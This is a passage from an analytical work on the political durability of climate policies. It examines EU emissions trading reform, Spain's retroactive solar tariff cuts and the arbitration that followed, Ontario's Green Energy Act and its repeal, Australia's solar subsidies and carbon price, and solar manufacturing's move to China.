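According to Mondaq's *EU ETS Review*, the Commission argues that the present rate would bring the cap to zero around 2040, which is more than the EU needs to meet its target of a 90 percent cut in net emissions by that year. If the present rate would bring the cap to exactly zero in 2040, the proposed rates would leave it at 17 percent of the starting quantity, or 340 million allowances in the earlier example.

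The plan is mixed by the three criteria that Leipprand and colleagues use. It lowers ambition compared with continuing at the present rate, but widens the system's scope to include more flights, smaller ships and waste incineration. Its design would become stricter in one respect, because companies would have to invest the full value of their free allowances in cutting emissions. However, the plan would also halve the reserve's intake rate to 12 percent and allow the Commission to buy up to 260 million tonnes of foreign emission credits, according to A&O Shearman's *The Revision Of The EU Emissions Trading System* (2026).

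Heavy industry wants to keep its free allowances without the investment condition. In a joint statement reported in SteelOrbis' *European energy-intensive industries seek stronger carbon leakage protection under EU ETS*, it also asked the EU to prevent a correction that could cut free allocation by up to 70 percent by 2040. Industry accepted the ETS in 2003 in return for free allowances, and more than twenty years later they are still its main lobbying demand. This looks like lock-in, although the ETS might not have survived without them.

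Some businesses also support a strict system. EEB's *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* (2026), a statement by a network of environmental groups, describes a clear split between companies investing in low-carbon production and those that want to avoid change. The EEB has an interest in presenting industry as divided, but the Spanish government has made a similar point, warning that a weaker ETS would punish companies that cut emissions early. If the EEB is right about the split, the companies that invested early failed to stop the Commission from proposing a cap that falls more slowly.

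On 22 October, Parliament voted by 474 to 82 to give industry more free allowances for 2026–2030, according to Votemap's *Free emission allowances for industry 2026–2030*. In April, the Commission had proposed to stop cancelling allowances in the reserve. Parliament and the member states agreed instead to keep cancellation but raise the threshold for it from 400 million to 700 million allowances, and Parliament approved this on 24 November by 403 votes to 78. One Czech member who supported the change called it small and cosmetic, according to Respekt's *Europoslanci schválili úpravu systému povolenek ETS*. Because cancellation continues, subsidised wind farms can still lower total emissions, though by less than before.

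The main reform was still undecided at the start of December. Parliament's industry committee had failed to agree on an opinion, partly because of a dispute over the investment condition. The environment committee was due to vote on 7 December, and ministers hoped to settle their position on 11 December, according to Dekarbo update's *Reforma emisních povolenek se komplikuje*. A leaked compromise among governments would further soften the rules on free allowances and foreign credits, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026).

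Centralisation may be less helpful now than it was in 2009. It stopped individual governments from weakening their own caps, but it also lets a majority in Brussels weaken the cap for everyone.

### Heating and road fuels

In 2023 the EU created a separate trading system, ETS2, for buildings, road transport and some smaller industries. Fuel suppliers must buy the allowances and will probably pass on the cost. A household whose gas boiler emits 3 tonnes a year would pay €135 more at a price of €45 a tonne.

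In November 2025 governments agreed to delay the start of ETS2 from 2027 to 2028 as part of the deal on the 2040 climate target, so the EU got a stricter long-term goal partly by postponing a carbon price. Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic want to wait until 2030. Opposition to ETS2 comes mainly from governments worried about household bills. Many of the poorest households live in countries where people still burn coal for heat, and wind farm subsidies do little to help families who can't afford to replace their boilers.

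The EU has tried to limit the political risk. If the price goes above €45 a tonne in 2020 prices, the ETS2 reserve can release 40 million extra allowances, twice as many as under the original rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch*. An €86.7 billion social climate fund is meant to pay for insulation and other help for poorer households. But by February 2026 the Commission had approved only Sweden's plan for spending its share, and 23 of the 27 countries had not submitted one, according to Népszava's *Elhalasztották az EU-s rezsiharcot*. Many households could face the new charge before they receive any of the money, unlike steelmakers, who received their free allowances when the original ETS began.

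Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and five other countries wrote to the Commission on 23 November to oppose any further delay. They argued that delay would prolong Europe's dependence on imported fuel and threaten clean-technology investment, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (2026).

The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had already written to the Commission to reject further changes to ETS2. Germany charges €55 to €65 a tonne for carbon from the fuels it covers, while many of its neighbours charge nothing. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Merz urges EU to stick to 2028 start of carbon price* (2026), the magazine *Der Spiegel* attributes the letter less to concern about the climate than to fear that German companies would remain at a disadvantage. On that reading, Germany defended ETS2 because of its own carbon price, not its subsidies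 for renewable energy.

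## Spain's retroactive cuts to solar payments

In 2008 Spain installed more solar power than Germany. Two years later it began to cut payments to plants already running, and in 2013 it abolished the tariff their owners had relied on. The subsidy had quickly created a large industry, but that industry could not protect its own payments, let alone campaign for stricter climate laws. Solar power grew again once it was cheap enough to do without the tariff.

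### A tariff with no limit on volume

Under a 2007 decree (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2007), solar plants of up to 100 kilowatts received 44 cents a kilowatt-hour. Plants of up to 10 megawatts received almost as much, but larger ones got only 23 cents. Developers therefore divided big plants into small ones on paper. A 20-megawatt plant that ran for 1,250 hours a year would earn €5.7 million at the lower rate, but €11 million if 200 owners each registered 100 kilowatts of it. Spaniards called these divided plants *huertos solares*, or solar orchards.

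The decree set a solar target of 371 megawatts. Once solar power reached 85 percent of it, the government had to announce a deadline at least twelve months away, and any plant registered by then would get the tariff. By the end of August 2007 solar power had reached 91 percent of the target, so the government set the deadline for late September 2008. The Spanish government's *Respuesta del Gobierno* (2022), a reply to a parliamentary question, explained that a solar plant took ten months to build, so the twelve-month window harmed nobody who had already invested or was about to. But the window also gave people who had not yet thought of investing enough time to do so. SolarPlaza's *Exploding Spanish PV Market Interesting For International Investors* (October 2007) pointed out that the decree did not limit how many megawatts could qualify before the deadline.

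*A Cautionary Tale* (del Río and Mir-Artigues, 2014) gives the fullest account of what followed. Developers installed nearly 500 megawatts a month in the summer of 2008. By the deadline Spain had about 3,100 megawatts, more than eight times the target. The government had meant investors to earn about 7 percent a year, but the best sites returned 10 to 15 percent. Panels were getting cheaper, some banks lent the full cost of a project, and investors were moving money out of a housing market that had begun to stall. Two interviewees thought the market had overheated before the government announced the deadline.

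Regional governments licensed and registered the plants. They had little reason to warn the central government, because they gained jobs and tax revenue while electricity customers across Spain shared the cost. The central government seems not to have understood the scale of the boom until about April 2008. That September it issued a new decree that lowered tariffs and set annual quotas, but only for later plants.

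### Electricity sold below cost

Spain's solar subsidies rose from €194 million in 2007 to €2.6 billion in 2009. Germany added such costs to electricity bills through a surcharge. Spanish governments instead kept regulated electricity prices below the cost of the system and turned the difference into debt, known as the tariff deficit.

In 2011, for example, renewable support cost €5 billion, or 18 percent of the cost of the electricity system, according to Linares and Labandeira's *Renewable electricity support in Spain*. Suppose customers paid €24 billion of the system's total cost of about €28 billion. The other €4 billion would become debt, which utilities could sell to investors with a government guarantee. At 6 percent interest over 15 years, the terms del Río and Mir-Artigues give, future customers would repay about €410 million a year, or €6.2 billion in total. To avoid the debt, the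 government would have had to raise prices by about 17 percent.

Solar support was 7 percent of the system's cost, or about €2 billion, so in this example the system would have run a deficit even without solar power. But solar supplied only 2.7 percent of demand, which made its support an obvious place to look for savings. By the end of 2012 the accumulated deficit was more than €29 billion, about 3 percent of GDP.

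Electricity bills did not show the full cost of the solar payments, so the cuts were not a response to angry customers. Del Río and Mir-Artigues report that most of the concern about cost came from politicians and officials, and they found no clear sign of what the public thought.

### The cuts of 2010 to 2013

The Socialist government of José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero made the first cuts to existing plants in late 2010. The 2007 decree had promised payments for a plant's whole working life, but a new decree stopped them after 25 years. Investors called this retroactive because they had already built their plants on the earlier terms. The government replied that a plant needed no support once it had paid for itself. It hoped this and other measures would save €4.6 billion over three years, half of it from solar power.

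A second measure, in December 2010, limited the hours per year for which a plant could receive the tariff. For fixed panels built under the 2007 decree, the limit was 1,250 hours. A 100-kilowatt plant in a sunny region that runs for 1,600 hours a year would have earned about €70,500 before the change. Afterwards it would have received the tariff for 1,250 hours and the market price for the rest. At a market price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would have earned about €56,800, almost a fifth less. Two investors told del Río and Mir-Artigues that some developers lost up to 30 percent.

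The government kept the price per kilowatt-hour the same but reduced the number of kilowatt-hours that earned it. Owners saw this as effectively a tariff cut, and the 2007 decree had stated that tariff revisions would not apply to plants already in service. As partial compensation, the government extended the payment period from 25 to 28 years.

Mariano Rajoy's conservatives took office at the end of 2011 and suspended support for all new renewable plants in January 2012. The suspension was the least retroactive of the cuts because it spared plants already running, though it froze applications from developers waiting for a place in the quota. Its defenders pointed to the deficit and Spain's excess of power stations. In 2009 the country had about 93,000 megawatts of capacity, while demand peaked at 44,000.

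The most drastic change came in July 2013, when Rajoy's government repealed the tariff itself, including for existing plants. The government instead promised owners a "reasonable return", calculated from what a standard plant of each type should cost to build and run. For example, an owner who had invested €1 million and expected to earn 12 percent, or €120,000 a year, would earn €70,000 at a return of 7 percent. If the owner had borrowed €800,000 of that at 6 percent, annual interest would be €48,000 in either case, so the profit would fall from €72,000 to €22,000.

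Investors objected that Spain had promised them a price, not a rate of return. The article of the 2007 decree that protected existing plants from tariff revisions also provided that revisions would guarantee "reasonable" returns, measured against the cost of money in the capital markets, so each side could appeal to the decree. Spain has since argued that the changes of 2010 to 2014 were necessary and proportionate, according to Chambers' *Investor–State Arbitration 2025* (2025).

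### Why the solar industry could not stop them

German turbine makers helped defeat a tariff cut in 1997 by talking about jobs. In Spain, by contrast, most solar jobs had disappeared before the government first cut payments to existing plants, according to figures from del Río and Mir-Artigues.

| Year | Solar subsidies | Solar jobs | Subsidy per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | €40 million | 6,300 | €6,000 |
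| 2008 | €991 million | 41,700 | €24,000 |
| 2009 | €2,634 million | 13,900 | €190,000 |
| 2011 | €2,403 million | 12,100 | €199,000 |

Well over half the solar jobs in 2008 were temporary, and many presumably ended when the rush to build did. Manufacturing could not make up for the lost jobs, since Spain imported €5.2 billion of solar equipment that year and exported only €250 million. But the subsidies were due for decades. By 2010 the industry consisted largely of panel owners, who could offer politicians few jobs in return for the subsidies.

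The owners also could not threaten to stop producing. Like the wind farms in Behmer's model, their plants kept running whatever the government did, so it could pay the owners less and still get the electricity. Kelsey argues that irreversible investments create a lobby for stricter policy, but such investments also weaken the investors' bargaining position.

The industry had grown too fast to organise well. It had no strong association before 2007 and several competing ones afterwards, and many of its members were small investors with a share in a solar orchard. Its one success came when the Senate rejected the limit on paid hours after the associations wrote to members of parliament. But the lower house upheld the limit in January 2011.

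The utilities were much better organised. Linares and Labandeira describe them as early supporters of renewable energy, because they profited from their wind farms. But they had also built too many gas plants. When demand fell in the financial crisis and renewable output grew, those plants went from running 6,000 hours a year to 2,000, and the utilities became fierce opponents of renewable support. Large industrial customers also turned against it after losing their protected electricity prices. In California and Brussels some utilities had moved toward clean power as they invested in it, but in Spain their losses on gas mattered more.

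The renewable energy companies were also divided. Wind supplied 15.6 percent of demand and accounted for 5 percent of system costs, while solar received about eight times as much support as wind per unit of electricity. Companies in the different technologies stopped lobbying together and put forward separate proposals.

Finally, solar owners had no major party to turn to. In Aklin and Urpelainen's model, a green government builds up a clean-energy lobby to restrain a brown successor. In Spain, however, the Socialists who created the solar boom were also the first to cut payments to existing plants, and the conservatives then went further.

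Linares and Labandeira mainly blame the loss of support from utilities and large customers, along with the pressure to eliminate the deficit. The financial crisis probably contributed to both. It reduced electricity demand and made a growing, government-guaranteed debt look dangerous just as bond markets were losing confidence in Spain. Germany had a larger solar boom in 2010–2012 and left existing contracts alone, but it had both stronger public finances and a stronger lobby, so it is hard to know whether better organised solar companies could have saved the Spanish tariff.

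### The fight over compensation

Spanish courts dismissed investors' claims in full in virtually all cases, according to Silván and Manzanedo (2025) in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*. Foreign investors could also use the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which lets them take a government to international arbitration if a change of policy harms their investment. NextEra, an American energy company, won about €291 million because Spain had denied it fair treatment and failed to protect its "legitimate expectations", according to PV Tech's *Spain ordered to pay €290m-plus over subsidy u-turn*.

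Spain has faced 52 such claims over its renewable energy cuts and lost 27, although it is still challenging several of the awards, according to Daily Jus' *2025 Arbitration Year in Review Spain* (2026). Most of the money remains unpaid. Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026) puts the debt at more than €2.3 billion, including interest and legal costs. The debt grows as Spain delays payment. One award of €28 million has risen to about €41 million, according to Cándido's *US authorises new seizures against Spain worth another 41 million euros*.

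Spain argues that EU law forbids it to pay the arbitration awards. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled against arbitration between a member state and investors from other member states, and the European Commission considers payment unlawful state aid. This defence has mostly worked inside the EU but mostly failed elsewhere. An Australian court ordered Spain to pay more than €469 million on four awards. *Spain Loses Appeal Over €291M Award In Singapore* (Simson, 2026) reports that a Singapore appeals court rejected Spain's claim of immunity in the NextEra case in October 2026. Even within the EU, Belgian courts have seized €482 million that was due to Spain's state air-navigation company, according to The Corner's *Belgian Courts Seize €482 Million from Spanish State-Owned Enaire*.

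In late September 2026 a federal court in Washington enforced four more awards. All four now belong to Blasket, which acquired them from the original investors, according to Akin's *Creditors Prevail Again* (2026). Hanson's *Renewables Investors Defend $400M Of Awards Against Spain* (2026) reports that other enforcement decisions were before the appeals court there in November. A creditor that buys an award has no particular reason to care about Spanish energy policy, so arbitration may compensate some of the investors without rebuilding the constituency for climate regulation.

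The treaty was also a weak deterrent. The €2.3 billion Spain owes is half of what the government hoped to save in three years from the 2010 measures alone. The cuts had other costs, since lenders charge more in a country that has already broken its promises.

### Solar power without the tariff

New construction had almost stopped by 2009 and stayed low for most of the next decade, until panels became cheap enough to revive it. In 2017 Rajoy's government, which had suspended all new support in 2012, held auctions in which solar developers bid so low that they expected to earn nearly all their income from the market. The Socialists returned to power under Pedro Sánchez in 2018 and were friendlier to solar power. By 2019 builders were at work on Núñez de Balboa, a 500-megawatt plant, according to pv magazine (2019). That one plant is larger than the whole country's target in 2007. The government's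 2019 plans called for 37,000 megawatts by 2030, about eight times what Spain had in 2012.

Here the cost effect worked with little help from the interest-group effect. The owners who fought for the tariff lost, but solar spread anyway because it no longer needed a tariff. According to Linares and Labandeira, the large markets that German and Spanish subsidies created helped lower panel prices, so Spanish customers had paid for part of that decline.

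Cheap solar power may also help explain why Spain defended strict EU emissions trading in 2026, although the politics of the Sánchez government could explain it equally well. The new solar companies sell much of their power at market prices, so they gain from carbon pricing, unlike owners on the old tariff.

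## Electricity bills and the backlash in Ontario and Australia

Spain turned much of the cost of solar power into debt, whereas Ontario and the Australian states put it on electricity bills. Australia in 2013 and Ontario in 2018 later elected governments that had promised to abolish a carbon price, and both governments did so within a year. Payments to wind and solar owners were only one of several reasons bills had risen. How much they contributed depends on the year and on whether one measures them against the whole bill or only the increase.

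### Ontario's Green Energy Act

Ontario's Liberal government passed the Green Energy and Green Economy Act in May 2009 to replace the province's coal plants by the end of 2014 and to create jobs during a recession. The feed-in tariff guaranteed 13.5 Canadian cents a kilowatt-hour for onshore wind power and up to 80.2 cents for small solar systems, for 20 years. Germany was paying the equivalent of 29 to 40 cents for solar power in April 2011, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Electricity Sector* (2011).

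Ontario already had a cheaper programme, which paid 11 cents for wind and 42 cents for solar. It attracted 1,000 megawatts in little more than a year, though it had been expected to take ten. The energy minister replaced it with one that paid higher prices and required developers to buy a minimum share of their equipment and labour in Ontario. This local-content rule made projects more expensive, since Chinese parts cost less than local ones. Ontario dropped the rule after Japan and the European Union won a case against it at the World Trade Organization in 2013.

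Within a year of the tariff's launch, enough people had a stake in it to blunt a cut. The government meant investors to earn 11 percent a year after tax, but owners of small ground-mounted solar systems could earn 23 to 24 percent, because those systems cost less than rooftop ones and got the same 80.2 cents. The province's power authority recommended a cut in February 2010. The government did not announce one until July, and more than 11,000 applications arrived in the meantime. After developers objected to the proposed rate of 58.8 cents, the authority settled on 64.2 cents and let everyone who had already applied keep the old rate. The Auditor General estimated that a prompt cut to 58.8 cents would have saved customers $950 million over 20 years.

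Ontario's renewable energy workers were a weak constituency for their size. The government expected renewable energy to support about 40,000 jobs, but 30,000 of them were construction jobs that would last one to three years, like the solar jobs that vanished in Spain. The Green Energy Act also angered rural communities by taking wind and solar projects out of the hands of municipal planners, so a council that didn't want turbines could no longer refuse them.

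### What raised the bills

When the Act passed, the energy ministry said the law would raise electricity bills by about 1 percent a year. Eighteen months later the ministry forecast increases of 7.9 percent a year for five years and attributed 56 percent of the increase to renewable energy and its grid connections. The first estimate had assumed 1,500 megawatts of new capacity, but by then the ministry was planning for 10,700 megawatts of wind, solar and bioenergy. Compounded over five years, the forecast rise in bills was 46 percent instead of 5, with renewables responsible for about 26 of the 46 points.

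Bills had already risen by an average of 26 percent between 2008 and 2010, for reasons that had little to do with the tariff. The Auditor General attributed the increase mainly to capital investment, the refurbishment of power plants and a new sales tax. People did not yet blame wind and solar, and in one 2010 survey only 14 percent of respondents thought renewable energy would raise electricity prices.

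Much of the later argument was about a charge called the Global Adjustment. Most Ontario generators have a guaranteed price, and customers pay the difference when the market price is lower. If a nuclear plant is guaranteed 6.8 cents a kilowatt-hour and the market price is 2 cents, customers pay the other 4.8 through the charge. The total came to $37 billion from 2006 to 2014, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Electricity Power System Planning* (2017). Only part of that money paid for green energy, because nuclear, gas and hydropower plants collect it too. The charge also grows whenever the market price falls, even if no generator is paid more.

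According to a University of Victoria project, renewable energy contracts, including some for hydropower, accounted for 30 percent of the Global Adjustment forecast for 2016. Ontario Power Generation, the public company that owns most of the province's nuclear and hydropower plants, accounted for another 30 percent, the privately run Bruce nuclear station for 22 percent, gas plants for 11 percent, and older private contracts for 6 percent. Solar power was the most expensive source at $475 a megawatt-hour, compared with $133 for wind and an average of about $108.

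The table shows electricity bill amounts in 2014 dollars a month for a home that uses 800 kilowatt-hours. It combines the 2014 figures in Environmental Defence's *Your Home Electricity Bill Study* (2016) with a forecast for 2020 from Power Advisory's *Components of an Ontario Residential Electricity Bill* (2014). Environmental Defence is a campaign group that favours renewable energy.

| Source | 2014 | 2020 (forecast) |
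|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | $37 | $35 |
| Wind, solar and bioenergy | $12 | $24 |
| Hydropower | $13 | $12 |
| Fossil fuels | $13 | $12 |
| Conservation programmes | $3 | $3 |
| All electricity supply | $78 | $86 |

Wind, solar and bioenergy made up about 9 percent of the 2014 bill, but they accounted for more than all of the forecast increase in the cost of supply, because other supply costs were expected to fall overall. Defenders of the Act could accurately cite renewables' small share of the bill, and opponents their role in pushing it up.

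The Auditor General's best-known figure, $9.2 billion, measures something narrower: how much more customers would pay over 20 years than if Ontario had kept the prices of its earlier programme. The province's grid operator put the extra cost at $5.3 billion after adjusting for the time value of money. Spread evenly, $9.2 billion is $460 million a year. Ontario's whole electricity system cost $18.9 billion in 2014, according to the Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Electricity Power System Planning* (2017). The decision to pay higher tariffs therefore added about 2.4 percent.

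Other decisions were expensive too. The government cancelled two gas plants at a cost of $950 million. Ontario also had far more electricity than it needed, because demand had fallen while the province added gas plants and renewables. Between 2009 and 2014, it spent $3.1 billion more on producing exported power than it earned from selling that power. Grid bottlenecks led to another $408 million in payments to generators. When regulated prices went up in November 2015, higher costs at Ontario Power Generation's nuclear and hydropower plants accounted for about 40 percent of the increase, according to the Ontario Energy Board's *New winter electricity prices for households and small businesses*.

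Ontario partly sheltered large companies, as Germany did. In 2016 they paid an average Global Adjustment of 5.25 cents a kilowatt-hour, while households and small firms paid 9.65 cents, according to the Ontario Energy Report. That may have kept large companies from objecting, but it left more of the cost with a larger group of voters.

The energy minister, Bob Chiarelli, defended the Act as a "Wayne Gretzky move", after the hockey player who skated to where the puck was going to be, according to CTV News' *Political decisions have consumers paying billions extra for hydro*. The forecast about solar power was right, but the purchasing strategy was poor because Ontario signed 20-year contracts just before solar prices collapsed. By August 2013, the province was offering new solar projects about half the original rate, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Electricity Sector* follow-up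 audit.

### Turbines and the Liberal vote

More than 50 local groups formed to fight wind farms, and many commentators blamed rural anger over turbines when the Ontario Liberals lost their majority by one seat in 2011, according to the conference paper *Policy Feedback in Renewable Energy Implementation*.

Stokes (2016), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, tested the idea with a natural experiment, in which something other than people's own choices decides who is affected. Developers normally look for communities that won't resist, so comparing places with and without wind farms would be misleading. In Ontario, however, communities had no power to reject a project, so turbine locations depended largely on wind speed. Stokes could therefore follow the same places across elections and compare those that got turbines with those that did not.

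Stokes reports in a summary of the study that the governing party lost 4 to 10 percent of its vote share where turbines were located. The effect reached about 3 kilometres from a turbine. Voters seemed to know which level of government was responsible and to punish it.

This is better evidence than most in the literature on climate politics, but it concerns a small number of people. If 2,000 of a district's 40,000 voters live near turbines and the Liberals lose 10 points among them, they lose 200 votes, or half a percent of the total, which matters only in a very close race. The design also cannot measure the effect of anger about electricity bills, because people who lived far from any turbine paid the same rates. The Liberals won their majority back in 2014, while the turbines were still standing.

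The result also reflects planning law as much as wind power. Farmers who leased land for turbines earned income from them, but their neighbours had the same view, received no payment and couldn't block the projects. A law that gave the neighbours a share of the revenue or a vote might have reduced opposition, although it would probably have led to fewer wind farms too.

The Liberals scaled back the subsidies well before they lost office. In 2012 they cut tariffs for new wind projects by about 15 percent and for new solar projects by more than 20 percent, and they cut the solar tariffs by about another third in 2013. That June they removed large projects from the tariff and promised competitive bidding with more say for municipalities. They also reduced the capacity in a deal with a Korean consortium, which included Samsung, from 2,500 to 1,369 megawatts.

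### The repeals of 2018

Ontario opened an emissions trading system in January 2017 and linked it to the markets of California and Quebec a year later. This appeared to follow the recommended sequence of a feed-in tariff and then a carbon price. But electricity prices were already a political liability when the carbon price began. The average cost of supply for households and small businesses had risen from 5.3 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2006 to a forecast 11.5 cents from May 2017, according to the Ontario Energy Board's *RPP Price Report* (2017). The government borrowed money that year to cut bills by a quarter, but it still lost the next election.

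Doug Ford's Progressive Conservatives won a large majority in June 2018, and the Liberals kept only seven seats. Ford had promised to scrap cap-and-trade and cut electricity bills by 12 percent. The Liberals had been in power for 15 years and had sold much of Hydro One, the public transmission company, so voters had reasons besides wind power to reject them. Still, opponents could easily present a carbon price on heating and petrol as another policy that raised energy bills.

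Ford's government revoked the trading regulation in July and passed a law to abolish the system that autumn. It also cancelled 758 contracts for early-stage renewable projects and claimed that customers would save $790 million. Cancelling these and other projects turned out to cost about $230 million. In December the legislature repealed the Green Energy Act and gave municipalities back their planning powers.

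Ontario's clean-energy companies could not prevent any of this. Hoffmann (2020), in *Self-reinforcing and self-undermining feedbacks in subnational climate policy implementation*, cites Ontario's tariff as a policy that gave producers material benefits without creating strong coalitions of support. But Ford left the contracts of projects that were already running in place, so owners of solar panels kept their 80-cent rate. In 2021 his government moved most of the extra cost of wind, solar and bioenergy from electricity bills to the provincial budget, so taxpayers now pay it.

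The subsidised plants kept running, but they did not lead to many more. Solar power supplied 2.2 percent of Ontario's electricity in both 2016 and 2024, according to the Ontario Energy Board's *2016 Supply Mix Data* and Centre Wellington Hydro's *Ontario’s System-Wide Electricity Supply Mix* (2025). Wind rose from 6.8 to 9 percent, partly because projects with older contracts were still being finished. The share from gas roughly doubled while nuclear reactors were shut for refurbishment.

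Ontario is now buying wind and solar power again. The grid operator invited bids in 2025, with the first contracts due in 2026, and developers need the local council's support. The province expects demand for electricity to grow, and new wind and solar farms are far cheaper than those of 2009. As in Spain, lower costs still favour renewable power even though the industry's lobby was defeated.

### Australia's solar tariffs

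Australian states began to pay households generously for solar power at about the same time. From January 2010, New South Wales offered 60 Australian cents for every kilowatt-hour the panels produced, so a household with a small rooftop system that generated 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year earned $1,200. Victoria also paid 60 cents, but only for power sent to the grid. A household there with the same system that used half its output at home earned $600 and saved perhaps $200 on its bill.

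New South Wales cut the rate for new customers to 20 cents in October 2010, after far more people signed up than it expected, and closed the scheme in April 2011. The Auditor General of Ontario's comparison for that month lists New South Wales at about 20 cents, while Queensland and South Australia still paid about 44. Within two years, most of the other states had also closed their high tariffs to new customers.

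Governments could easily close a scheme to newcomers, because people who have not yet bought panels do not organise, but they found it much harder to cut payments to existing owners. In May 2011 a new conservative government in New South Wales proposed reducing the 60-cent rate to 40 cents for households already receiving it. Solar owners protested, some of the government's own backbenchers joined them, and the premier dropped the plan within weeks. Western Australia's government announced a similar cut in August 2013 and abandoned it within days.

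Spanish solar owners had no such success, although they had much more money at stake. The Australian owners were ordinary households in every electorate, including many that conservatives needed to win, and each household's payments were too small to look like profiteering.

### The carbon price and the bills

Julia Gillard, Australia's Labor prime minister, had said before the 2010 election that there would be no carbon tax under a government she led. She then needed the support of the Greens and independents to stay in office, and they wanted one. The carbon price began in July 2012 at A$23 a tonne and was meant to become an emissions trading system after three years. At that price, a household that used 6,000 kilowatt-hours of mostly coal-fired power a year would pay about A$125 more for electricity. The government raised the income tax threshold and increased pensions, and calculated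 that the average household would gain slightly more than it lost.

Compensation did not make the policy popular. Tony Abbott, the conservative opposition leader, campaigned against the "carbon tax" as a cause of rising bills. The carbon price did raise bills. New South Wales' price regulator allowed an average increase of 18 percent in July 2012 and attributed about half of it to the carbon price and most of the rest to network charges. But regulated prices had already risen about 17 percent the year before, when there was no carbon price. Network companies had spent heavily on poles and wires to meet stricter reliability standards and expected growth in demand that didn't happen, and regulators let them recover the money from customers.

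The national competition regulator later found that network costs were the largest cause of the increase in electricity prices over the decade to 2018. They made up 48 percent of the average household bill in the eastern and southern states in 2015–16, while environmental schemes, including solar tariffs, made up 7 percent. The solar share was much larger in some places. Queensland's regulator estimated in 2013 that the state's 44-cent tariff would add about $276 to a typical annual bill by 2015–16, more than twice what the carbon price added for the household in the example.

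Abbott won the election of September 2013, and Parliament repealed the carbon price in July 2014. Electricity prices fell by about 5 percent that quarter. Network charges were a bigger burden, but a new government could not simply repeal them. The carbon price was an easier political target because it had a name and a starting date, and introducing it had broken a promise. After the repeal, households kept most of the compensation that was meant to make them accept the carbon price.

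### What outlived the carbon price

More than a million Australian homes had solar panels when Parliament voted on repealing the carbon price, but their owners made no visible difference to the outcome. Those on a fixed tariff had no more reason to defend the carbon price than their German counterparts, and even an owner who used 1,000 kilowatt-hours of solar power at home saved only about $20 more a year because of it.

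Australian households kept their federal solar subsidy, which is separate from the state tariffs. Under this scheme, electricity retailers must buy certificates from new solar systems, which lowers the price a household pays for panels. In 2014 a government review suggested closing the scheme or phasing it out faster, and solar companies and owners campaigned against that in marginal seats. In 2015 Parliament cut the target for large wind and solar farms from 41,000 to 33,000 gigawatt-hours but left support for small systems unchanged.

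Solar households probably helped the scheme survive, but it was also easier to keep than the state tariffs had been. It pays once, at installation, so there is no 20-year commitment to keep paying for people to resent. The number of certificates per system falls every year, and less subsidy was needed as panels got cheaper. Abbott also lacked a majority in the Senate, where a small party led by the mining magnate Clive Palmer supported repeal of the carbon price but refused to weaken the renewable energy target.

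The limits on industrial emissions are harder to credit to solar owners. Abbott's government created the safeguard mechanism, which set emission baselines for Australia's largest industrial sites, but the baselines were so loose that they hardly restricted anyone. Labor returned to power in 2022 and tightened them from July 2023. They now fall by 4.9 percentage points a year until 2030. A plant that starts with a baseline of 1 million tonnes and keeps its output constant will have a baseline of 657,000 tonnes in 2029–30. If it still emits 1 million tonnes, it must buy credits for the other 343,000.

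The reform passed mainly because the government had changed and the Greens, whose votes Labor needed in the Senate, supported it in return for a ceiling on total emissions. Conservatives had created the mechanism, which made it awkward for them to attack, and major business groups wanted a settled policy after a decade of reversals. Clean-energy money may have played a small part, though it came from investors rather than from households with rooftop solar panels. Climate 200, a fund that helped independent candidates win seats in 2022, had donors with investments in renewable energy, and one of the senators it supported voted for the reform.

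The safeguard mechanism also does not appear on electricity bills, since it covers about 200 large sites and puts no effective limit on power stations. Ontario's experience suggests that keeping carbon charges off household bills matters more to their survival than support from solar owners. Only about 30,000 small generators in Ontario had contracts under the tariff, too few to influence an election, yet the province still charges large industrial emitters for part of their emissions. The charge on household fuels, which the federal government imposed after Ford abolished cap-and-trade, ended in April 2025. Ontario keeps its industrial charge because federal law would otherwise impose one, but the charge has also been much easier to maintain politically than one on petrol.

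Australia has expanded its support for small systems. Since July 2025, when more than 4 million homes and businesses already had solar panels, the federal scheme has also taken about 30 percent off the price of a home battery. The conservative Liberal Party, in opposition, abandoned its commitment to net zero emissions in November 2025 but did not propose to remove the rooftop subsidy. The safeguard mechanism is due for review in 2026–27, when the government must consider how fast baselines should fall after 2030.

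## Solar manufacturing's move to China

Advocates of policy sequencing expect a subsidy to create an industry in the country that pays for it. German electricity customers paid for much of the world's early solar market, and for a few years Germany had some of the world's largest solar factories. Most of those factories have closed, and China now makes about four fifths of the world's panels. Germany lost part of the lobby that its feed-in tariff had created, but Chinese mass production made solar power much cheaper for every government that wants to limit emissions.

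### Europe's shrinking share

Europe made 1,040 of the world's roughly 4,022 megawatts of solar cells in 2007, according to *PV Status Report 2008* (Jäger-Waldau, 2008). That year Q-Cells, from eastern Germany, overtook Japan's Sharp as the world's largest cell maker. But Germany alone installed 1,100 megawatts, more than all of Europe made, so Europe was already a net importer of solar equipment.

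China took the lead in solar cell production in 2008, making 2,400 megawatts to Europe's 1,900, according to World of Renewables. In 2009 world production grew by 56 percent, to 11,500 megawatts, while the EU's stayed at about 2,000, according to CORDIS's *Photovoltaic power grows in EU*. Europe's share of production thus fell to 17 percent, although its output had not yet fallen. That year Europe installed 5,800 of the world's 7,400 megawatts of new solar power, as Renewable Energy Magazine's *Three quarters of new solar systems world-wide installed in the EU* reports.

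Then companies began to fail:

| Year | Company | Country |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Solyndra, Evergreen Solar | United States |
| 2011 | Solon | Germany |
| 2012 | Q-Cells | Germany |
| 2013 | Conergy | Germany |
| 2013 | Suntech's main subsidiary | China |
| 2016 | SunEdison | United States |
| 2017 | SolarWorld (and again in 2018) | Germany |
| 2017 | Suniva | United States |
| 2025 | Meyer Burger's German subsidiaries | Germany |

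Suntech's failure shows that high European costs were not the only problem. There were too many factories worldwide, and prices fell too low for many Chinese companies as well.

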